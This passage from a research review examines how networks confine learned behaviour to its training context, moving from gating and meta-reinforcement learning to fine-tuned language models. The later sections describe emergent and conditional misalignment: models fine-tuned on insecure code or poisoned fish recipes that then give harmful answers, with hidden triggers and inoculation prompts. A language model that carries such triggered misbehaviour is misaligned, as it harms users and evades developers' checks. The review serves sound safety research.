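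About 35% of the active units ignored the context and encoded a compromise between the two tasks. Switching them off did not hurt performance. Switching off the context-specific units instead lowered accuracy to about 70%, and the mistakes came on pictures where the two contexts required different answers. A rule that added the two positions would be right about 75% of the time if the positions were independent and evenly spread around the centre. The trained network therefore contained a context-free solution that its context-specific units overrode.

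Networks with large initial weights learned the task up to ten times faster. Their hidden layers mostly reproduced the similarities among the input pictures, and noise in the pictures harmed their performance more. Adding a penalty on squared weights made these networks learn in the rich way, so developers need not rely on the initial weights alone.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that training always produces features that ignore context. But the conditions favoured learning to use context, because both contexts were common, a dedicated input indicated which one applied, and ignoring the context produced many wrong answers. A maze with no chests left, if rare in training, would create much less pressure to use context.

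Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) extended the race analysis to learned gates in *Make Haste Slowly*. They identified the gates a rectified linear network had learned by finding a gated linear network that behaved the same way throughout training. One of their tasks resembles matching coloured keys to locks. Two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they match. A third input is +Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so it is enough to determine the class by itself.

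A network could use one pathway for each class. The first two inputs then cancel out over the two examples in the class, and the pathway learns from a correlation of Δ/2. Alternatively, it could use one pathway for each of the four examples, which learns from a correlation of √(2 + Δ²)/4. The stronger correlation wins the race, and the two are equal when

Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82.

Below this value, the networks learned the combination of the first two inputs even though the single cue would have been enough. Networks can therefore learn a feature that combines two signals first if the simpler cue is weak.

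In their larger task, the network had to list the properties of an object. Some properties were the same in all three contexts, and others applied in only one. The network learned a common pathway that was always active and three others, each active in two contexts. No unit was specific to a single context. The output was correct because the pathways' errors cancelled.

Suppose an output should be 1 in the first of three contexts and 0 in the other two. The common pathway learns the average, 1/3. The pathway that is inactive only in the first context contributes −2/3, and the pathways inactive only in the second or only in the third contribute 1/3 each. In the first context the active pathways add up to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, and in the second to 1/3 − 2/3 + 1/3 = 0. If an unfamiliar context activated the common pathway alone, the output would be 1/3. A network could therefore assign a key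 the correct value in every trained context and still give a useless key some value in a new one.

With four and five contexts, each additional pathway was again active in all the contexts but one, so adding contexts increased sharing, even though the network had learned its own gates. If the same holds for two contexts, each of these pathways would be active in just one, which agrees with the many context-specific units that Flesch and colleagues found.

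Training still favoured sharing in networks with a second hidden layer. The first layer became common to all contexts, and the gates formed in the second. The common pathway formed around epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the contextual pathways formed only around epoch 12,000. The argument about one signal and two predicts this order.

Gates can be harder to learn when no input indicates the context. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) used gradient descent to train both the weights and the gates of a network that had to infer the current task from its errors. When the gates adapted faster than the weights, stayed positive and had a limited total strength, each pathway specialized in one task, and the gates learned to switch between them. Without these constraints, both pathways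 relearned the current task after every switch. Training on each task in long blocks helped the pathways to specialize, but an agent that mixes experience from thousands of mazes in every update doesn't get such blocks. Gates that respond to errors would also fail to prevent the agent from overvaluing the key, since they could close only after it had done so.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (October 2026) describes a network with three layers of 300 units that learned five rules at once, under a penalty that favours setting weights to zero. Groups of weights came to serve particular rules, although nothing in the design separated them. This shows that a penalty can encourage specialization. But each rule had its own block of outputs, and the network computed all five rules for every input, so it never had to suppress a signal in one context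 and use it in another.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that in one type of network trained on 11 tasks, most units contributed to both of two unrelated tasks, and only 30% were specialized. The two functions were clearly separate in combinations of units. A search for a single "key held and chest still closed" unit could therefore miss a gate spread over many units. The matched pictures suggested for Keys and Chests would reveal the gate's effect whether it is in one unit or many.

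## Agents that work out their task as they act

The gates described so far depend on something in the agent's input, such as a closed chest. But a chest may look the same whether or not any key opens it. The agent can then find out only by trying, and it needs a memory to use the result. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train an agent with a memory on many tasks without telling it which one it is facing, so to do well it has to infer the task from what happens when it acts.

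### Learning with fixed weights

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its state through several episodes of one task and resets it before the next task. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all of a task's episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this goal implicitly rewards early exploration, because what the agent discovers in one episode helps in later ones. After training, the agent can improve at a new task with its weights fixed, because its internal state changes.

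Duan and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, with unknown chances of paying out. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the trained agent won 6.7 times on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a calculation that comes close to the best possible strategy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the index. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network evidently had enough capacity for the harder problem, but reinforcement learning had failed to find the solution.

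Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed the same idea, and one of their experiments includes a means that is useful only once. The agent has eleven arms and five pulls. One arm gives a reward of 5 and nine give 1. The last gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm gives 5. This informative arm gives 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gives 1.4. Over five pulls, though, starting with the informative arm yields 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the others one by one until the agent finds the best. The informative arm is worth pulling only until the agent knows which arm gives 5, and the trained agent pulled it once and then kept to the best arm. The agent's recurrent layer had only 48 units.

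Another of their experiments helps distinguish planning from reliance on stored values. In each round, the agent chooses between two actions. The first usually leads to room 1 and the second to room 2, and one room gives rewards far more often than the other. Suppose the second action happens to lead to room 1 and a reward. An agent that repeats whatever was rewarded would choose the second action again. The trained agent switched to the first, which is the more reliable way to reach room 1. A planner would do the same, although the training algorithm did no planning. Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations are possible. Still, memory seems to give an agent some of a planner's ability to stop using a means to a goal as soon as the evidence changes, without further training.

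### The value of a key that may not work

Suppose that keys open chests in 950 of 1,000 training tasks and are useless in the other 50, and the agent can't see which kind of task it is in. A working key sticks in the lock on 20% of attempts, while a useless key always fails. Opening the chest earns a reward of 1, attempts carry no penalty, and the agent keeps trying. The table shows how many tasks of each kind remain, on average, after a run of failures.

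| Failed attempts | Tasks with working keys | Tasks with useless keys | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 190 | 50 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 38 | 50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 50 | 0.13 |

A value function trained on squared error learns the average reward across cases it can't distinguish, which is why the one-feature model ended at 0.99. An agent with a memory can distinguish any cases with different histories, so it averages only over cases with the same history. After three failures, that average is 7.6/57.6, or 0.13. The mix of training tasks determines the probabilities, so nobody has to give them to the agent.

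Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same numbers. The agent starts 95% sure that keys work, which is odds of 19 to 1. Each failure has a probability of 0.2 if they work and 1 if they don't, so it multiplies the odds by 0.2. The agent's confidence falls to 79%, 43% and 13%. In general, after a history h, the value is

V(h) = Σᵢ P(task i | h) · Vᵢ(h),

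where Vᵢ(h) is the reward that the agent, behaving as it does, would go on to earn in task i.

This works as a gate on the key's value, with the probability that keys work replacing the chest signal. The gate closes gradually, so after two failures with a useless key, the agent still values it at 0.43, the best estimate its experience allows. An experimenter looking for misplaced value in such an agent should therefore compare its estimates with these probabilities, not with zero. The gate needs little capacity because the agent only has to remember a count of failures.

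An agent can still learn to recognize useless keys when they are very rare in training. If one task in 1,000 has them, the agent starts 99.9% sure that keys are useful and needs five failures to fall below 50%. At one in a million, it needs nine. In principle, then, a few distinguishing cases in training can be enough. Real training is less efficient, because it can stop before correcting an error that so rarely reduces reward.

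If keys work in all 1,000 training tasks, an ideal learner's value for keys starts at 1. After three failures, an average of eight tasks still match what the learner has seen. Keys work in all eight, so the value stays at 1. It stays there after any number of failures, because bad luck is the only explanation that fits the training data. A larger network would learn the same value, and more tasks of the same kind would only confirm it.

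### How close trained agents come to the ideal

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it starts with the right probabilities for each task, updates them by Bayes' rule and acts to get the highest expected reward. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with this ideal on 14 tasks simple enough for the ideal to be calculated. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted the next observation in a random sequence, such as the flips of a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks' layers were 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits, and the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starts.

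For the prediction tasks, the researchers added up the divergence between the network's probabilities and the ideal ones at every step. For the bandits, they compared total rewards, since several strategies can be equally good. By the end of training, both differences were close to zero. The ten networks behaved differently early on but converged on the same solution, as one would expect when the training data determine the answer.

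Mikulik and colleagues also compared the calculations inside the two kinds of agent. To predict a coin of unknown bias, the ideal agent only needs to store the number of heads and tails. They trained a small network to translate the trained agent's memory into the ideal agent's memory. When the ideal agent used this translated memory, its outputs closely matched the trained agent's. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, and they suspect this is because the trained networks store more than they need, for instance by representing heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, likewise concluded from several small experiments that the memory acts as a belief about which task the agent is in.

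These tasks are far simpler than a maze seen as pixels. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the ideal strategy and training reaches it, and *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives the same two conditions. Networks with too little memory could not match the ideal strategy. Capacity is therefore necessary, as the confinement view holds, but the 50-armed bandit shows it may not be enough.

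### Larger agents and more tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is the largest test of how size and variety affect this kind of learning. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has its own rules for what happens when objects touch. A yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube, for example, and the agent may have to discover this for itself. An object can therefore be an essential means in one task and useless in another. Ordinary variety among the tasks thus supplies many distinguishing cases.

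The agent got between one and six trials at each training task. The world reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one handmade task, some pairs of objects combine usefully and the wrong pair disappears. The agent tried different combinations at first, and with more trials it went straight to the right objects.

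Bauer and colleagues varied the size of the Transformer, the main part of the agent's network, from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Larger agents scored higher, and their advantage grew with more trials. The advantage was especially clear at the 20th percentile, the score that an agent exceeds on four fifths of the tasks. This suggests that larger agents could adapt to a wider range of tasks. But the largest agents first had to imitate a smaller trained agent. Without this step, a network of 265 million parameters did much worse than one of 23 million.

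The researchers also compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion. The bigger pool raised scores at both network sizes they tried and helped the larger network more, which is consistent with the confinement view. They infer that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a smaller pool. Most of these comparisons used a single random start, although they report that results varied little between starts.

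Size also helped language models in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and gave them three attempts at each puzzle with the earlier attempts still in view. They then tested the models on two games not used in training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table gives success rates on the third attempt for a model with 8 billion parameters.

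| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None on these games | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rewarded for single attempts | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Rewarded over three attempts | 0.55 | 0.59 |

All the trained models had practised on the same games, so the difference between the last two rows comes from rewarding the model over several attempts. Lin and colleagues compared models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The larger ones gained most on the third attempt and little on the first, where the largest sometimes did worse. The researchers suggest that larger models may use the first attempt to gather information.

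In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) used imitation instead. They trained a network with 928 million parameters to predict a skilled demonstrator's action from a shuffled list of past situations, actions and rewards. The training set covered 209 tasks, from robot control to heating buildings. As the researchers lengthened the list from nothing to 500 entries, the network's predictions steadily narrowed to a smaller range of actions. They would expect this from posterior sampling, in which an agent randomly picks a possible task, weighted by how probable it currently thinks each one is, and acts as if it were in that task. Such an agent, if 43% sure that keys work, would try the key about 43% of the time.

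The 2025 agent from Polubarov and colleagues, the first Vintix, adapted well on its training tasks but poorly on new ones. When given demonstrations, their new agent reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrator's score on unseen tasks in four of the ten domains. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight domains but worse in two that involve handling objects with robot arms or hands. They conclude that its ability to explore on its own is still limited. Because they trained on more tasks and changed the method at the same time, the improvement could come from either.

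None of these studies measured the value of a means directly. They recorded scores, actions and, in the work of Mikulik and colleagues, memory states. The informative arm comes closest, but that evidence also consists of the agent's choices. Lin and colleagues' training method doesn't use a value function. The Adaptive Agent has a value estimate that draws on its memory, so the measurement would be possible with that agent. An experimenter could hide whether keys work, record the estimate for a held key after each failure and compare it with 0.95, 0.79, 0.43 and 0.13. Repeating this at several network sizes would directly address the question about capacity.

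### When trying a key costs reward

An agent that collects keys without trying them in a lock learns nothing about whether they work, so its confidence stays at 95%. Attempts have carried no penalty so far, but suppose each one now reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. With a single chest, an attempt is worthwhile if 0.8 times the probability that keys work exceeds 0.2, so the probability must be above 25%. Starting at 95%, the agent should stop after three failed attempts, when the probability has fallen to 13%. If keys do work, it will give up on them in only 0.8% of cases.

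With ten chests and plenty of keys, testing can be worthwhile even if the agent is only 20% sure that keys work. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.16 and, counting only the first chest, loses 0.04 on average. But a success also shows that the other nine chests are worth opening, at an average net reward of 0.75 each. Including those later rewards, the test gains about 1.04 on average. An agent early in training, however, may not yet know how to use a success. For that agent the test loses 0.04 on average, so training teaches it to leave keys alone, and it never gets the experience from which it could learn to use them.

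Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found this trap in practice. In their bandit problem, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others average 0, though some give much more. Four of five agents trained with the method of Duan and colleagues learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total of 50 over 100 pulls. All five averaged 56.1, whereas agents trained with separate policies for exploring and for using the results earned 127.7. The original method worked well when the safe arm gave nothing, so that exploring did not mean giving up reward. In a maze where rewards were usually negative, agents trained with that method learned to spin on the spot.

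Wang and colleagues' agent did give up reward for information, perhaps because one pull of the informative arm identified the best arm with certainty, so what it learned was easy to exploit. Whether an agent explores therefore depends on more than how much reward it must give up. The exploring policy in Norman and Clune's proposed remedy does not avoid penalties and could be unsafe outside a simulation. They also note that the Adaptive Agent's developers found it always maximized the reward of the current trial. It may have done well because its tasks seldom required it to give up immediate reward.

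The trap leads the agent to place too little value on a useful means, which is the opposite of the mistake in hoarding. More capacity would not obviously help, because the agent's own behaviour keeps the evidence it needs to correct this out of its training data.

### Beyond the training tasks

The inferences an agent learns to make are suited to the tasks it trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose chances of paying out always added up to 1, so a win on one arm suggested that the other was less likely to pay out. These agents did well on new pairs of the same kind, but when the two chances were unrelated, they did worse than agents without this training. The Adaptive Agent failed a handmade task in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another, although human players managed it. Bauer and colleagues explain that such situations are extremely rare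 in its training world. The agent failed to recognize a means to its goal, and in a key game the same narrowness could prevent an agent from recognizing that a means had become useless.

The closest real case to an agent that starts at 100% is the sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues, which trained only with reliable partners and kept following a misleading one. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it repeated the wrong route even after the partner had left. The agent was repeating the route from memory, which it could have used to correct the mistake.

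The comparison with the key is inexact. A working key sometimes fails, so an ideal learner can attribute any number of failures to bad luck. If following a partner perfectly had never reduced the agent's reward in training, a loss would have probability zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined in that case. The agent's behavior would then depend on how its network happens to generalize. The agent was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have strengthened its habit of following. Its developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners, which would give it some initial doubt, and losses could then increase that doubt.

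A Bayes-optimal agent also does not become cautious when it meets something that training left out. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that such agents act in new situations as if the degree of uncertainty were known. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents act differently when they lack knowledge, and reports that these worked in simple decision problems. An agent trained this way might detect that a long run of failed keys was unlike anything in its training, even if it had no other explanation for the failures.

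An agent could also continue training. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) argues that adaptation through memory is not guaranteed to work far from the training tasks, because the agent learned the whole procedure from those tasks. Adjusting the weights by gradient descent remains a sound way to learn from new data. An agent that kept updating its weights could therefore correct the value it gives a key, even where its memory would never change that value, though perhaps as slowly as the two-feature model did.

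## Narrow training in large language models

Continued training can correct what a network has learned, but can also teach it more than the developer intended. Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on examples of one narrow task. Researchers have used fine-tuning to study whether a narrowly trained behaviour spreads more widely in larger models, and whether mixing in other data confines it.

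Most of these studies don't measure learned value, because they use supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a prompt with a sample answer, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. This involves no reward or value function, and the trained behaviour usually isn't a means to anything. The studies can show whether a network ties a behaviour to the context in which it learned that behaviour, much as an agent would have to tie the key's value to the closed chest, but not how highly an agent would value a useless key.

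### From insecure code to unrelated harm

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though the fine-tuning examples contained none of this. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

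The training examples fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, "be harmful". None of them showed how to answer questions about anything other than code, just as mazes that always have a chest give no example of a useless key. The model's behaviour was a mixture of the two rules. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of its answers to the ordinary test questions were misaligned, compared with 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

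### Does the behaviour spread further in larger models?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed for nearly all the open models. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They measured the severity of the spread of misalignment as the secure copy's average rating minus the insecure copy's.

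Across the 13 models, the correlation between severity and number of parameters was 0.67 (p = 0.012). Most of this correlation comes from the models above 200 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, had a gap of 3.74 points, and GPT-4o, whose size outsiders estimate at 200 billion, had a gap of 2.38. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant gap with both seeds, and the smallest models had almost no gap. In one outlier, GPT-OSS-20B, the insecure copies scored 0.97 points better than the secure ones on average, though the difference was not significant with either seed.

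Size can't be the whole explanation. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same number of parameters but no training as an assistant, had a gap only half as large, and GPT-OSS-120B had no significant gap. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that 13 models are too few to establish a cause, and that differences between model families or the results of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could produce the correlation.

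Smaller models show no such trend. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues, which tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones tended to be less misaligned. That result was not significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. Schreiber and Goldstein think both results are consistent with a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, below which training on insecure code rarely causes misalignment. This is only a reasonable guess, because there are so few models above the threshold.

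Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation either. They fine-tuned eight open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to dangerous advice. For each kind, they measured how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour the fine-tuning had used up:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

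If 20% of a model's answers were bad before fine-tuning and 60% were bad afterwards, Δ is 0.5. A model with 14 billion parameters had the highest average Δ, 0.565. The 70-billion model scored 0.306, an 8-billion model scored 0.236, and a 32-billion model from the same family as the 8-billion one scored 0.197. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between size and Δ was about −0.12, close to zero.

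The 14-billion-parameter model also lost nearly seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so part of its score may reflect lost competence. One of the largest models, with 27 billion parameters, scored only 0.001, perhaps because its unusual design kept the fine-tuning method from reaching much of the network. Each combination of model and data set had only one training run.

The content of the training examples also affects the spread. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they fine-tuned became measurably misaligned, including the small ones, and the correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90. But reckless medical advice is close to the test's questions about harm and safety, so the test partly measured the trained behaviour itself.

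These results don't support the idea that extra capacity alone confines a behaviour to its context. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters can easily represent "insecure code, but only when asked for code", yet the behaviour spread most in the largest models. However, their training data didn't require them to learn that condition, so the comparison shows only what large models do when the data fit both the narrow behaviour and the broad one. Larger models may have a more readily available feature for "harmful assistant" that fits all the examples, which would be another case of training favouring shared features.

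### Spread that begins late in training

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein also conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that stopping early usually avoids it. They saved copies of each open model at intervals during its roughly 40 training steps. In the seven runs that ended in significant misalignment, the last saved copy without significant misalignment had already learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding skill. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the skill reached 93% by step 8, and the ratings on unrelated topics fell sharply only after that. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

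In the two-feature model, longer training removed the value of a useless key, but only because the data included useless keys. The coding data had no comparable examples, so longer training could not correct the spread and apparently increased it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the spread generally grew as training loss fell, in models from two families. The two findings are compatible, because a model's score on the task can level off while its loss on the training examples keeps falling. Zhang and colleagues then varied how the learning rate rose and fell while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice, but no schedule produced a solution that fitted the examples equally well and spread less.

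This suggests another explanation for the correlation with size. Larger models may fit the same 5,400 coding examples more closely, and that alone might make them show the behaviour more outside coding. Comparing models of different sizes at the same training loss would help separate the effect of size from the effect of closer fit.

Early stopping has limits too. With medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task on average, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of the skill. A copy also counted as safe if its gap was not statistically significant, so a small gap could have gone unnoticed. The early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B got good ratings on neutral sentences, but when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, it did about as badly as the fully trained one.

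### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues studied such hidden tendencies by building sets of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set with 20% fish dishes, then asked it the usual test questions and matched versions that mentioned the sea.

The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness, with no mention of fish, was the same as before. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was "How do I make a quick buck in the maritime industry?", and 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

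So mixing in harmless recipes made the misalignment depend on context, but the context was broader than the training condition. The poison had appeared only in fish recipes, but the model gave misaligned answers in conversations about the sea that involved no cooking, and those answers went well beyond bad recipes.

Extending the two-feature model shows how this can happen. Let the target be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and give the model three features: "recipe", "sea-related" and "sea-related recipe". All three are active for a fish recipe, so their weights must add up to 1. Only "recipe" is active for the harmless dishes, so its weight must be 0. That leaves a total of 1 for the other two, and gradient descent from zero gives each of them 0.5. The model then outputs

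- 1 for a fish recipe,
- 0 for a chicken recipe,
- 0 for an ordinary question, and
- 0.5 for a question about a fishing trip.

Adding more chicken recipes doesn't change these numbers, but adding a harmless answer to a sea-related question that isn't about a recipe would. It would force the weight on "sea-related" to 0 and move all the weight to the feature that matches the training condition. The calculation reproduces the pattern in GPT-4o but greatly overstates its strength, since the real rates were below 10%.

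Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, repeated the recipe experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with about 7 billion parameters, and found a different pattern. Qwen gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions, 17.8% of questions with a marine cue and 25.3% of questions that followed a sentence about cooking. The three-feature model can't explain the last figure if training has finished, because four fifths of the recipes were harmless and should have reduced the weight on "recipe" to 0. Gradient descent raises that weight at first and lowers it later, so incomplete training is one possible explanation, and the 5.4% on ordinary questions also suggests it. GPT-4o's gate looked tighter, but its larger size may not be the reason, because the two models differ in many other ways and the teams used different training settings and judges.

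### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

The harmless data can also be unrelated to the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations in which the assistant was helpful and honest. They then tested the models with the usual questions, either alone or with an instruction to put the answer into a template as a string in the programming language Python. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training on two of the mixtures.

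| Model and share of insecure code | Ordinary questions | Questions with the Python template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Adding a small amount of ordinary conversation to the training data fixed almost all of GPT-4o's bad answers to ordinary questions. Raising the share of conversation from 10% to 80% made little difference to its answers when the prompt used a template that looked like code but asked for something else. The model learned how to behave in conversation, but this did not carry over to the template.

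Training on the two kinds of data in sequence worked much better than mixing them. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, only 0.41% of its answers in the template were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate without the template, and the misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. The conversations didn't contain the template, so the later training evidently weakened the behaviour itself as well as restricting where it appeared. However, a developer who checked only ordinary questions would have missed the misalignment that remained.

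### Harmless answers in the harmful context

The three-feature model implies that the most useful examples would combine the context of the harmful data with a harmless answer. Mai and Kaczér tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice about computer security, law or medicine, after which between a third and two fifths of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding 1,080 ordinary requests with harmless answers reduced this share to between 1.9% and 5.6%. But the misalignment came back when the user mentioned the subject of the bad advice before asking an unrelated question, for example by describing a password update and then asking how to make money quickly.

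Their remedy keeps half of the 1,080 harmless examples and replaces the other half with altered copies of the first. Each copy keeps the original answer but adds a sentence from one of the fine-tuning prompts, usually before the request but sometimes after it. In one copy, the user complains about security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from the film *Frozen*. The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned when an unrelated question followed a sentence about the subject of the fine-tuning.

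| Harmless examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 ordinary requests | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half as many, each used twice | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| The same, with everyday sentences added to the copies | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| The same, with sentences from the fine-tuning prompts | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The amount of data and the number of training steps were the same in every row. With the best mixture, the model also kept the narrow behaviour, still giving bad advice on at least 92.9% of new requests about the subject it had trained on. It had learned roughly the condition the training data were meant to convey.

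This is strong evidence for the distinguishing-cases view, and the third row also gives the confinement view some support. Everyday conversational sentences unrelated to the bad advice produced most of the improvement. They apparently taught the model that a remark accompanying a request doesn't determine what kind of answer to give, and the lesson carried over to remarks about security, law and medicine. Varied data can therefore help with contexts it doesn't contain, if it varies in the right respect.

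Mai and Kaczér tested only one model, so they can't show whether a larger one would need fewer such examples. They read all the remaining misaligned answers and found that most responded to the opening sentence instead of the question. If a user mentions a health problem in passing and the model gives bad medical advice about it, it's debatable whether the behaviour has spread.

In the key example, the equivalent would be a room that looks just like one where a key is useful, except that the chests are open. Mazes without keys or chests would correspond to the ordinary requests, and training on them could leave the learned value of a useless key almost unchanged.

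### Supplying a context during training

A developer can also try to create a gate on purpose. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Developers hope the model will show the behaviour only when given the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed the technique in October 2025, in separate papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

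Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

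Tan and colleagues explain this by the size of the training error. A model instructed to speak Spanish already assigns a high probability to a Spanish answer, so the error on the example is small and training on it does little to change the model's general behavior. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the developer deliberately provides the feature that explains the examples.

In one test of inoculation, researchers first taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar test with a character named Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that most strongly produced a behaviour before training were generally the best at preventing the model from learning it.

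One of their experiments resembles the case of the classifiers that relied on backgrounds. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test reviews reversed this relationship. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading cue. However, the developer has to know the cue, since instructions about a different one, such as food, worked much worse.

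The method also reduced emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. However, some other instructions could bring the misalignment back.

### Unexpected triggers

Dubiński and colleagues found that these triggers could be benign. After inoculated training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or a direct, honest assistant. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

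In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, each with a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this behaviour in nine of ten training runs, but when the prompt included that instruction, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in some runs, as did unrelated instructions that shared a few words with the original. One trigger produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the random seed.

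The model had therefore tied the behaviour to something like the instruction's wording, even where the meaning was the opposite. Training did not discourage this, since every example of the behaviour included the instruction and no example used similar words without the behaviour. A second inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the twentieth century, had much narrower triggers, so it is hard to predict how broad the triggers will be.

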